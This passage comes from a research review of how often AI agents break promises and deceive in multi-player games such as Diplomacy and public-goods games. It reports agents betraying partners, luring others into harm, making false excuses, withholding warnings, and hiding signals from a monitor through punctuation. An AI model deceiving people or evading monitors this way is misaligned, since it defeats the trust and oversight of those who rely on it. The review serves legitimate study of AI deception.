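The threat of punishment keeps players honest only if honest players usually escape it. Suppose the four partners in the first example believe every report, and after each honest meeting the partner falsely accuses A of cheating with probability f. Honesty is then worth 1/(1 − δ(1 − f)), because A's dealings may end even if it behaves well. Cheating is still worth 2, so A stays honest only if δ(1 − f) is at least 0.5. If one honest meeting in five leads to a false accusation, the lowest discount factor that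 keeps A honest rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If half of honest meetings do, A always cheats.

An accuser can also profit just by threatening to make a false report. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2020) models someone who deals with a series of workers. Each worker can send a public message about whether they were paid, but outsiders do not see the dealings themselves.

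Suppose a client hires a new contractor each period. The job costs the contractor 4, and the client pays 5 on completion. If a contractor reports that the client did not pay, later contractors refuse to work, which would cost the client more than 5. An honest contractor does the job and makes a profit of 1. A dishonest one does nothing and privately threatens to report the client for nonpayment unless the client pays 4.9. The client pays because the report would do the same damage whether or not the contractor had worked.

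Every contractor would rather earn 4.9 by extortion than 1 by working. But once nobody works, the client has no future business to lose, so the client ignores the threats and pays nothing. Barron and Guo prove that no equilibrium includes any work or pay if contractors can commit to such threats. The same public reports would sustain cooperation without the threats.

They give several examples from online markets. Some Airbnb hosts changed guests' accommodation at the last minute and deterred refund requests by writing scathing reviews of those who complained. In eBay's early days, sellers threatened dissatisfied buyers with bad reviews. TripAdvisor and Etsy prohibit extortion, but acknowledge that they can do little about threats sent outside their own messaging systems.

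To prevent this, an accuser's power has to depend on how the accuser behaved. Barron and Guo find that investigating whether the contractor worked usually helps, even if the investigation is sometimes wrong, because a report from a contractor who worked can then carry more weight. Investigating whether the client paid usually does not help, because it does not show whether the client owed anything.

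Lasting ties between the client and each contractor can also help, because the contractor can reward the client for refusing to pay for work the contractor hasn't done. In Barron and Guo's model, such ties can support effort that costs the contractor at most three times the difference in value between a good and a bad relationship. If a good relationship is worth 2 more than a bad one to each side, contractors will do jobs that cost them up to 6, provided the client is patient enough and the work is worth doing. When ties are weak, extortion still keeps effort low.

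### Gossip in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that people can benefit from reports they cannot verify. *Gossip and the Efficiency of Interactions* (2016) describes a trust game in which one player, the trustor, decides whether to trust another, the trustee, who can honour or abuse that trust. A third person watched the trustee and could send a message to the trustor who would meet that trustee in the next round. The two had never been paired before.

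Some of the messages were false, but the players still achieved much better results overall than in a version without gossip. A control treatment showed that being watched could not explain the improvement, so the messages mattered. This result is more encouraging than Ali and Miller's theory, but the witness here was a third party, whereas Bob was also the victim and could profit by cheating the person he should have warned.

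Fonseca and Peters (2017), who also studied gossip experimentally, write that doubts about accuracy could reduce the benefit in two ways. Inaccurate reports make it harder to avoid bad partners. And if players expect others to disregard gossip, they have less reason to behave well. In the four-partner example, if partners ignore every report, A has only the victim's reaction to fear, and honesty again requires a discount factor of 0.8.

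## Broken promises in the game of Diplomacy

Players can punish a double-dealer only if they discover the broken promise. In the board game *Diplomacy*, they often discover it within minutes, because players make promises about their next moves just before revealing those moves. Researchers have used the game to measure how often AI programs break private promises and what they gain by doing so.

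### The rules that matter

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. The number of supply centres a player holds determines how many armies and fleets they can maintain, and a player who captures 18 of the 34 on the map wins. Every turn begins with negotiation, when any two players can talk in private. The players then reveal their orders at the same time, and those orders do not have to match what they said beforehand.

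Players need one another because all units are equally strong. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives the example of a red unit in Burgundy and a blue unit in Gascony that both try to enter Paris. Neither gets in unless another unit supports it. The supporting unit may belong to a different player, so much of the negotiation is about who will support whom.

A unit can carry out only one order per turn. If Austria promises the same army's support to both Italy and Russia, it must break at least one promise. Neither country can react before the orders take effect. If the army supports Russia, Italy learns that Austria broke its promise, but not what Austria promised Russia. A researcher with a record of all the messages can see both promises, which helps explain why *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues,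 2025) calls the game a canonical testbed for studying alliances and deception.

### Broken promises and deceptive ones

A researcher can find a broken promise just by comparing a message with the orders that followed, but whether the promise was deceptive depends on what the speaker intended. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Germany promises England that it will move a fleet to Sweden. If the fleet goes elsewhere, there are several possible explanations.

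| Why the fleet did not go to Sweden | Was the promise a lie? | Did Germany deceive England? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany planned all along to attack England in Norway | yes | yes |
| Germany changed its plan and hid this from England | no | yes, by silence |
| Germany changed its plan and told England in time | no | no |
| Germany made a mistake in writing the order | no | no |

A researcher who compares only the original message with the final order would count all four as broken promises. In the second case, Germany might also have said nothing because it ran out of time. Wongkamjan and colleagues still call that deception because it leaves England with a false belief, but under a definition that requires intent, it is only a failure to communicate.

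A player can also deceive another without promising anything, so a count of broken promises would miss some deception. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop one of Meta's *Diplomacy* programs, describes an example in Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026). He was playing a version of the game in which players cannot talk, against Diplodocus, another Meta program. It repeatedly supported his units for no tactical purpose, which he took as an offer to cooperate. When he left himself slightly exposed, it attacked at once.

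### Agents that agree and then deviate

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, added negotiation to AI agents that had learned to play without talk. The agents did not use ordinary language. They could only agree on contracts about the next turn, under one of two protocols:

- In the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract is a peace agreement. Neither side may enter the other's provinces or supply centres, or help anyone else to do so. The contract takes effect if both sides propose it.
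- In the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract specifies every order that both sides will give. Each agent can propose one contract to each of the others. It then chooses a single contract from those it has proposed or received, and two agents have a deal only if they choose the same one.

The agents looked for good contracts by simulating the next turn and balancing how much each side would gain compared with having no deal. When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not with the Propose-Choose protocol, and up to 1.56 times as often with the Mutual Proposal protocol.

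Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. A "Simple Deviator" accepts a contract and then moves as if it had none. A "Conditional Deviator" assumes that its partner will keep the contract and looks for its own best response, whether or not the contract allows it. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

These broken contracts do not fit neatly into the table above. Neither kind of deviator has decided on a betrayal when it accepts a contract, and a Simple Deviator may keep the contract by chance. But accepting a contract does not restrict what either deviator does next, even though their partners rely on that acceptance.

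Two kinds of defensive agent respond to a broken contract for the rest of the game. "Binary Negotiators" refuse all further deals with the offender. "Sanctioning Agents" also try to make it lose, by choosing the moves with the highest value of

own chance of winning − α × offender's chance of winning,

where α was 1 in the experiments. Binary Negotiators reduced or eliminated the deviators' advantage. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than they did. Each defensive agent reacts only to breaches of its own contracts, so this deterrent does not depend on victims telling anyone else.

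A more careful deviator, the "Learned Deviator", keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. Kramár and colleagues adjusted these two thresholds so that the agent would win as often as possible against six Sanctioning Agents.

| Learned Deviator's results | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
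| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn on which it started to deviate | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a deviation | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Wins in games with a deviation | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won than a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

In a game with seven equal players, each would win about 14% of the time. The Learned Deviator succeeds far more often than that after a betrayal, but it betrays others only when they are already weak, so it might have won many of these games anyway. Kramár and colleagues note that people sometimes play the same way, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game.

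Sanctions do not make honesty completely stable. Imposing them puts an agent at a disadvantage, particularly when many others break contracts, so agents that keep learning may stop punishing or start to break contracts too. Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a system for tracking reputations, could help.

These experiments show that unreliability can benefit an agent, but they provide less evidence about double-dealing. Under Propose-Choose, an agent can have only one contract per turn, so it cannot make conflicting deals with two partners. Under Mutual Proposal, it can agree to peace with all six other players and attack only one, but the win rates do not show how often this happened. The Learned Deviator's thresholds for becoming unreliable are not specific to a partner, so once it reaches them, it may break any contract that conflicts with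 the move it prefers.

### How Cicero connected its messages to its plans

Cicero, a program that Meta introduced in 2022, negotiates in English. According to Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, it played 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, with an average score of 25.8% compared with their 12.4%. It produced its messages as follows:

1. A planning program used the board and the conversations so far to predict the other players' moves, and chose Cicero's own.
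2. Cicero combined its planned moves with moves it wanted the recipient to make and thought likely. The researchers call this combination an intent.
3. A language model wrote possible messages to match the intent.
4. Filters rejected messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or would harm Cicero's prospects.
5. Cicero updated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and played the latest version at the end of the turn.

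To teach the language model how words relate to plans, the researchers labelled messages from past human games with the moves each message implied. They inferred these moves with a separate model trained on exchanges in which the players did not appear to be lying.

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that this design made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partner", but acknowledge that it sometimes contradicted its plans. Before any filtering, experts judged 93% of its messages in 126 situations consistent with its plan and 87% consistent with the state of the game. In a separate test, the filter for messages that contradicted the plan caught 65% of them. But the computer scientist Jonathan Gratch said in USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* that an inconsistency rate of about 10% suggested Cicero was "saying a lot of crap", and questioned how much its dialogue had contributed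 to its success.

Cicero's design also allowed it to break promises. Its messages reflected its own plan only for the current turn. For later turns, it used a model that imitated human players, so it could promise a long alliance without planning one. Even its plan for the current turn could change after it sent a message. Suppose that Cicero sincerely promises to support France's attack on Belgium, but a message from Germany then persuades it to help Germany instead. Unless Cicero tells France about the change, France will rely on the old promise.

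At any moment, Cicero had a single plan for its own moves, which guided its messages to everyone and made it less likely to promise the same unit to two players at once. It also took account of what each player could not know. When it was arranging an attack with an ally, for example, it predicted the victim's moves by assuming the victim did not know about the arrangement.

Zijlstra, in Dharna and colleagues, explains how Cicero could mislead a player without stating a false plan. When Cicero intended to attack someone, it generated honest messages about the attack, but the filter rejected them all because sending them would have harmed Cicero's chances, so the victim heard nothing. Cicero also sometimes stopped replying to an ally after the ally rejected its proposal and suggested something less useful.

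If Cicero had annoyed a player it still planned to work with, it often began the next negotiation by apologising. It claimed that it hadn't seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra suspects that it learned this from people, who often say such things after a silence. The excuse often worked, as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same player. The check against its plan would not have caught the excuse, because the plan covered only future moves.

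This is evidence that Cicero treated partners differently, since it could keep talking to an ally while going silent towards the player it was about to attack. But it is one expert's recollection, with no indication of how often this happened. It also suggests that "largely honest" fairly describes what Cicero said about its current plans, but not everything it led people to believe.

### Two dozen games against people

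Wongkamjan and colleagues tested Cicero in 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. The people knew they were playing against a program, but not which players it controlled. They entered their planned orders before each negotiation, and the researchers recorded Cicero's intents. A language-processing program extracted the moves that players promised or suggested in their messages, so the researchers could compare the original plans, the messages and the final orders.

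A commitment counted as broken if a player promised a move that was not in its final orders. The player's original plan was used instead to detect persuasion. A suggestion counted as successful if the player had not originally planned the suggested move but included it in the final orders. People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero's suggestions to people.

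The comparison cannot reliably separate lies from changes of plan. People recorded their plans before the negotiation and might have changed them by the time they made a promise, so the researchers also asked them to mark which of their own messages were lies.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Rate per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
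| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |

Cicero thus appears to have broken its commitments less often than people did. The rates are low partly because they include messages that promised nothing. The detection method was also unreliable. Only about half of the messages it flagged broke a commitment, and it missed 29% of all the messages that broke one. For instance, it could not recognise the betrayal of a general alliance because it looked only for specific moves.

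People marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 45 of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all messages people sent. But people wrote to Cicero more often, so it is fairer to divide by the number of messages sent to each kind of recipient, which gives about 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for people. The researchers attribute the difference to people's belief that Cicero does not hold grudges.

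This is the study's clearest evidence that players treated some partners differently from others. Broken commitments do not show the same pattern. People broke slightly fewer per message with Cicero, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The totals combine many players, so they do not show whether the same person was honest with one partner while lying to another.

People suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. Its silences, errors and changes of plan may have looked like dishonesty. Its success does not show that honest negotiation wins games. In another 180 games among copies of Cicero, those that could exchange messages about moves gained only about 0.2 more supply centres than those that sent random messages, and the true difference may be zero. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

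### Promises by general-purpose language models

Cicero required special training and a separate planning program. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary language models, which played from a written description of the board and could message everyone or selected players. A preliminary analysis of eight games per model tracked the promises four models made while playing as France.

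Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, served as judges. The first found and classified promises in the messages. If there were several possible promises, it kept only the one it was most confident about. The second checked whether the next set of orders fulfilled the promise. The average share of promises that the playing models broke ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. The table shows the rates for different kinds of promises.

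| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack the recipient | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% | 34.1% |
| To stay neutral | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% | 25.3% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% | 62.3% |
| To support a unit | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% | 74.4% |

Kimi K2 made more promises to attack than the other models, but this explains little of its high overall rate of broken promises. If it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini 2.5 Flash, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

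Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand the strategic cost of different promises and break those that would limit them most. A simpler explanation is that some promises are easier to keep. A model can stay neutral by doing nothing, but it has to give a particular, valid order to support a unit. The analysis counted any failure to act as a broken promise, whether the model had planned a betrayal, forgotten its promise or written the order incorrectly.

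In the main tests, the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, and models had particular trouble with support orders. Invalid orders alone are too rare to explain why models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to attack or support. Models also tended to leave their units where they were. In a separate experiment with different instructions, Mistral Small initially left units in place with 58.9% of its orders. A model that does this would break many promises to act but keep most promises to stay out of the way.

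The judges may also have made mistakes. In a check on 50 messages, three versions of GPT-4o with different settings agreed 84% of the time, which the researchers describe as moderate agreement after allowing for chance. Since all three were the same model, they could have made the same errors. The percentages are a better measure of how often the models' actions failed to match their words than of deception.

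### Unreliable with everyone, or only with some?

Duffy and colleagues found that models broke more promises to their immediate neighbours, which is their only finding about different partners. The models may have chosen to betray the players they had most reason to attack. But a power can also come into conflict most easily with its neighbours, so a model that ignored all its promises might produce the same pattern.

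Keeping one promise and breaking another is weak evidence of double-dealing. If a model forgets half of its promises at random and makes one to B and one to C, it will keep exactly one of them half the time, without favouring either partner. It would be stronger evidence if the model regularly kept its promises to B and broke those to C when it gained from doing so. Promising the same unit to both would also be stronger evidence, though a model that loses track of its conversations could do this by mistake.

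Researchers' instructions can also cause a model to treat players differently. In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues put a model in charge of Turkey, with every other player hostile to it, and told it to improve these relationships. The instructions required some private messages and suggested trying different approaches with different players. Lying succeeded in 11% of attempts when the researchers specified it as the method, while a fake administrator's command succeeded in 31%. All the targets were copies of Mistral Small, so the results are better evidence of how gullible that model is than of whether models choose to double-deal.

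Li and colleagues compared how people and language models used eight negotiation tactics, including building rapport, apologising and sharing information about third players. Each model answered the last message in a conversation from a human game. The models offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did, although further training on successful human conversations narrowed the gap. The experiment involved one conversation at a time and did not check whether anyone kept a promise, so it cannot reveal double-dealing.

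### Evidence of what a model planned

Two 2026 studies outside *Diplomacy* look more directly at whether models know they are breaking a promise. One of them, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models in six simple games in which players publicly announced their actions before choosing them. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios, and most of the models did so without saying they knew they were breaking a promise. Their silence gives no direct evidence that they intended to deceive, though it does not prove they were unaware of breaking the promise.

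*When Agents Lie* (2026) found much clearer evidence of planning. Its agents wrote private reasoning before making a commitment. In the games where models broke their commitments most often, this reasoning already described the later deviation in more than 90% of cases. This shows that the commitment was false when the agent made it, which researchers cannot establish by comparing messages and actions alone. The same models kept almost all their commitments in some games and broke almost all of them in others, so a rate from *Diplomacy* may be a poor guide to how a model would behave elsewhere.

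Even planned deception did not always leave the group worse off. In a game based on diners who share a bill, agents running the Llama model broke 98.4% of their commitments but still earned 2.99 on average, more than the equilibrium payoff of 2.00. GPT agents broke a similar share (96.7%), but they all ordered the expensive meal every time and earned exactly 2.00.

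## Language-model agents with private channels

The *Diplomacy* experiments did not settle whether language models deliberately keep their word to some partners and break it with others. Other multi-player games provide more evidence, but researchers use "private" for three different things: messages that only some of the players can see, written reasoning that no other player reads, and unannounced actions that the other players learn about only afterwards.

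An agent needs private messages to tell two players different things, so researchers can test directly for double-dealing only in games with private channels. An agent that publicly announces a plan and then does something else has still told every player the same thing. Its private reasoning may show that it lied, but not that it treated the players differently.

### A team with an elected manager

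In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave language models all three kinds of privacy. Five agents each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The researchers multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally, so each token returns 0.32 to the agent that contributed it. If all five contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If one agent contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, it ends with 45.6 tokens and the others with 25.6 each.

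One agent serves as manager and sees what each of the others contributed, while they see only the total. The manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and up to 10 on rewards. Each punishment token takes 3 tokens from the recipient, and each reward token gives the recipient 3. The manager can cut a lone free-rider's 45.6 tokens to 15.6 by spending all 10 punishment tokens on it.

Before contributing, each agent can send one public message to the group and one private message to a single recipient. Every five rounds, the group elects a manager, and candidates can offer private deals to individual voters. A voter could promise its only vote to two candidates, and a candidate could promise its whole reward budget to each of several voters.

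The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen Plus. In most games, all five agents ran the same model. The table shows how many private messages the agents sent per 100 turns, where a turn is one agent's part in one round. The last two columns count only messages that the researchers classified as deal offers, first with an unpaid manager and then with a manager who received a salary of 5 tokens per round.

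| Model | Private messages, all experiments | Deal offers, unpaid manager | Deal offers, paid manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 43.2 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 32.1 | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 13.4 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Gemini | 4.0 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Grok | 1.0 | 0 | 1.4 |

Claude and Qwen offered deals even when the job was unpaid, and three other models began to do so once it came with a salary. Across all the experiments, Claude's messages were mostly deal offers (19.6 per 100 turns) and friendly remarks (18.6), with a few about how much everyone should contribute (4.0). Only Claude warned others of punishment, which it did 13 times, always while campaigning. Almost all of GPT-4o's private messages were friendly remarks.

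### Who broke the deals

Seyedin and colleagues could trace some deals from the offer through the vote to the reward. Only 18% of these were fulfilled. The voter broke 39% and the manager broke 33%. Claude's deals were more likely to hold than Qwen's.

The manager had little reason to pay the rewards it had promised, because they cost tokens and a manager that broke a promise was unlikely to lose the next election. Incumbents won all 27 elections in groups running a single model and 44 of 48 in mixed groups. Votes for challengers tended to split among several candidates.

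Like the broken promises in *Diplomacy*, these figures show that the agents were unreliable, but not that they were double-dealing. The researchers did not compare all the deals each agent made before the same vote, which would be necessary to test for double-dealing. They measured deception only in public messages, by comparing each agent's stated contribution with its actual one.

The count of deals is also uncertain. Seyedin and colleagues define a deal offer as an exchange of a vote for a reward, but three of their four published examples are only proposals that both agents contribute more, with no mention of a vote. They have not yet checked the categories against human judgement. If the count includes offers that the voter never accepted, some of the deals counted as broken were never agreed.

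### Private talk and cooperation

In another experiment, Seyedin and colleagues removed the manager and varied only which messages the agents could send. The averages for the six models were as follows.

| Messages allowed | Turns with any contribution | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 5.9 |
| Private only | 70% | 9.5 |
| Public only | 92% | 14.5 |
| Both | 92% | 14.7 |

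Moellers and colleagues found the same order in an experiment with human suppliers and retailers, where private chat raised total profit and open chat raised it further. Gemini was an exception, contributing in 55.5% of turns without communication but in only 31.5% with private messages alone.

Seyedin and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of private messages to side deals and promises that nobody could enforce. A simpler explanation is that a private message reaches only one other agent, while a public one reaches them all. Five agents trying to agree on a contribution would need many more private messages than public ones, even if every agent were honest.

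Adding a private channel to a public one did not make public promises less honest overall. Qwen, which lied far more than the other models, broke 33.5% of its public promises when it could speak only in public and 20.3% when it could also write in private. Secrecy about punishment may have had a larger effect. In games with a manager, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke none of their public promises when everyone could see whom the manager had punished and why. When agents could not tell who had punished them, these models broke between 2.0% and 4.3%. Seyedin and colleagues advise caution about differences this small.

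### Who receives the warning

An agent can also mislead others by keeping a warning from them. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tests this with four agents and four rooms, three with food and one "death room". Only one agent, the informed agent, knows which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone does. Before each agent chooses a room, they can all talk in public or send private messages to named players.

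An agent alone in a food room scores 2, two agents who share one score 1 each, and larger groups score nothing. An agent in the death room loses 1. If all four agents know which room to avoid and coordinate perfectly, they score 2, 2, 1 and 1, for an average of 1.5. If one of them enters the death room, the other three can each take a separate food room and score 2. The informed agent therefore gains an average of 0.5 when another agent enters the death room, while that agent ends up an average of 2.5 worse off.

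The researchers did not tell the informed agent to deceive anyone. They tested eight recent models in this role, each in 49 games. They classified the informed agent's behaviour as deceptive in 73% of all games, with rates ranging from 6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 suggested the death room to another agent in 90% of its games. Grok 4.6 more often withheld the information, by staying silent or endorsing a plan that would send another agent there.

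Casey and colleagues define deception broadly, to include leaving other agents uninformed, whether or not the informed agent means to mislead them. Suggesting the death room to another agent is much clearer evidence of deception, although the agent suggesting it may occasionally have confused the rooms, which had random names.

Double-dealing in this game would mean warning one player while luring another. Casey and colleagues would classify such a game as a mixture of honest and deceptive behaviour. Based on their published totals, at most about 7% of games fall into that category, and in some of those an agent may have just changed its mind. The informed agent may have had little use for double-dealing, since it could benefit from a victim without an ally.

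Honest warnings did not always help either. Agents that challenged a warning entered the death room twice as often as those that did not.

### Betrayal and hidden signals

Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026), in *Fig*, built games specifically to bring out certain behaviours. Given a description of a behaviour, their system changes an existing game or invents a new one in which that behaviour might benefit an agent. They define betrayal as breaking an established arrangement, commitment or expectation to gain an advantage. Covert coordination means working with another agent towards a shared goal through hidden or indirect signals while concealing this from the other players or an overseer.

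Five models played each game three times, with instructions to play to win. The researchers excluded Claude because it refused too often. The table shows how often the models tried each behaviour, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

| Behaviour | Average attempt rate | 95% confidence interval | Scenarios with at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betrayal | 49.7% | 39.2–60.6% | 31 of 38 |
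| Covert coordination | 13.3% | 5.3–22.5% | 8 of 24 |

In one of the games, agents can create a private channel inside a message that others can read. A sender knows whether a hidden number is 0 or 1, and a receiver has to guess it. A monitor penalises the sender if its messages reveal the number. The sender can still pass it on through punctuation, because the receiver takes "Received." to mean 0 and "Received!" to mean 1.

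Gu and colleagues' definition of betrayal does not require a third player. In one family of scenarios, an agent gains a single partner's trust by making promises, then breaks one in a later round. The 49.7% is therefore a rate of disloyalty in games designed to tempt the models, and is weak evidence of whether they would stay loyal to another player while betraying the first.

Agents outside such games may find channels that nobody intended them to have. Casey and colleagues cite a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but coordinated through an unsanctioned message board.

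### Public promises and unannounced actions

Two of the studies mentioned in the discussion of *Diplomacy* used the same six games, with every message public and only the final action private. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive meal gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment than a cheap one but adds 6 to the bill, of which that diner pays 1.2. Each diner therefore gains 3.8 by ordering the expensive meal, but all five are better off if everyone orders the cheap meal than if everyone orders the expensive one.

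In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues found that models broke their announcements at an average rate of 56.6%, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Models took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain by breaking an announcement without harming the group, compared with 38.4% of the opportunities to gain at the group's expense.

The agents in *When Agents Lie* played ten rounds and saw one another's choices after each. Some became more honest without becoming more cooperative. When one Claude agent dined with four GPT agents, nearly all of them initially announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the expensive meal. Since everyone ordered it anyway, lying no longer gained them anything.

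Other groups did not adjust. A single agent running Meta's Llama model often ordered the cheap meal after four Claude agents had announced that they would do the same. It earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Llama seems to have treated their announcements as commitments, even though its own were often false. The Claude agents exploited it while making the same public statement to everyone, so this is not double-dealing.

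### Were the broken promises planned?

Most models in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* usually showed no awareness that they were breaking their promises, while the agents in *When Agents Lie* had usually planned to break theirs. The apparent disagreement between the two studies, which share Jerick Shi as first author, comes largely from differences in what the researchers asked the models to do.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, the models did not write their own announcements. The prompt told a model what it had supposedly announced and what the others had announced, then asked for its action and a brief explanation. GPT-5.1 scored the explanations for 20,428 broken announcements from 1 to 5. A model received 1 if it did not mention its announcement and 5 if it reasoned strategically, for example by noting that nobody could see its choice. A low score shows that the model did not discuss the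 announcement, but it is not evidence about planning, because the model had no chance to plan what to announce.

In *When Agents Lie*, each agent first answered separate questions about what it would do and what it would say, then made its announcement and chose its action. A broken promise counted as premeditated if the announcement already differed from the planned action. The separate questions may have suggested to the agents that what they said and what they did could differ.

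The table shows the share of announcements that agents broke when all five ran the same model. The figures in brackets are the share of those broken announcements that were premeditated.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| Going to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
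| Fishing in a shared lake | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Finding at least one volunteer | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Contributing to a shared pool | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Working for a reward set by the lowest effort | 15% (76%) | 0% (none broken) | 25% (75%) |

The paper describes the full range, from 0% to 98.6%, as the behaviour of a single model, but the lowest figure belongs to Claude and the highest to Llama. GPT planned almost all of its broken promises in the restaurant game but very few in the game where the group needed a volunteer. There, an agent may have sincerely announced that it would volunteer, then decided it was no longer needed after hearing that others would too, in which case it changed its plan rather than lied.

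In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where the agents gathered resources and talked freely. The prompts did not mention deception or strategy. Even among agents with fully aligned goals, 28.65% of messages were deceptive, compared with 21.65% among competing agents. Competing agents often stopped communicating and hoarded resources, so the per-message rates make the two groups look more alike than they were.

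Of the rounds that the researchers classified as either premeditated or impulsive, about one in five was premeditated when the agents had aligned goals, compared with about four in five when they competed. But between 61% and 93% of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message, because the agents withheld information instead.

The same tendency could produce all three results. Suppose a model consistently favors the expensive meal but tends to sound cooperative. If researchers assign it the announcement "cheap", it may order the expensive meal and explain only that this gives a higher payoff, which counts as unaware deception. If they ask beforehand what it will do and say, it may write "expensive" and "cheap", which counts as premeditated deception. If it doesn't have to announce anything, it can leave its plan out of its messages, and researchers who examine only those messages will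 miss the deception.

All three studies also depend on what the models write. *When Agents Lie* acknowledges that a private plan may not reflect the process that determined the action.

### What reasoning and speech reveal

In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) compared private reasoning with public talk in *Werewolf*, where villagers have to identify two hidden enemies. They gave one player a different goal from its team, such as surviving at any cost or helping the other side win. The player's private reasoning changed distinctly with its goal, but its public statements changed much less.

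A model's actions could reveal more than its speech. One villager, the Doctor, protects a player each night. Google's Gemma model protected itself 15.3% of the time when it played this role for its team, and 70.3% of the time when its goal was to survive. However, the other players could not see the Doctor's choices. The researchers also assigned the selfish goal, so the results show how well a model's speech can conceal such a goal, but not whether the model would adopt one by itself.

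*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) studies *Among Us*, another game with hidden enemies. Deception can take several forms even when all the talk is public, including false claims, concealed information and statements that invite a wrong conclusion. Of these, only false claims have to involve a lie.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) classifies false declarations in a game about shared natural resources by what the agent did next. In a bluff, the agent announces an attack but doesn't carry it out. In a diversion, it announces one target and attacks another, and in a backstab, it signals peace and then attacks. A diversion can alarm one player and leave the other unprepared with a single declaration and no private channel.

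### Do the games invite deception?

Many of these experiments encourage agents to behave selfishly. Seyedin and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own earnings, and the rules mentioned "private deal messages" before any agent had proposed one. Gu and colleagues told theirs to play to win. Such instructions may lead a model to treat deception as part of the game, as a person might in poker.

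Explicit permission to lie increases deception. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, agents' declarations about their next move were false 44% of the time without permission and 65% with it. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), permission led agents competing for contracts to make more deceptive statements but did not help them win more often. Agents in both studies also deceived others without permission, but they still had an incentive to do so.

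Gu and colleagues compared some of their specially designed games with ordinary versions. The special designs increased attempts at the target behaviours by 10.9% on average, so the models often attempted these behaviours in the ordinary versions too.

The strongest evidence against attributing the deception to the games is that models behave differently under the same rules. GPT-5.6 Terra deceived others in 6% of its *Four Bridges* games, while three other models did so in all of theirs. Casey and colleagues also shifted the internal activity of an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, in a direction associated with honesty, and its deception rate fell to 0% in the same game.

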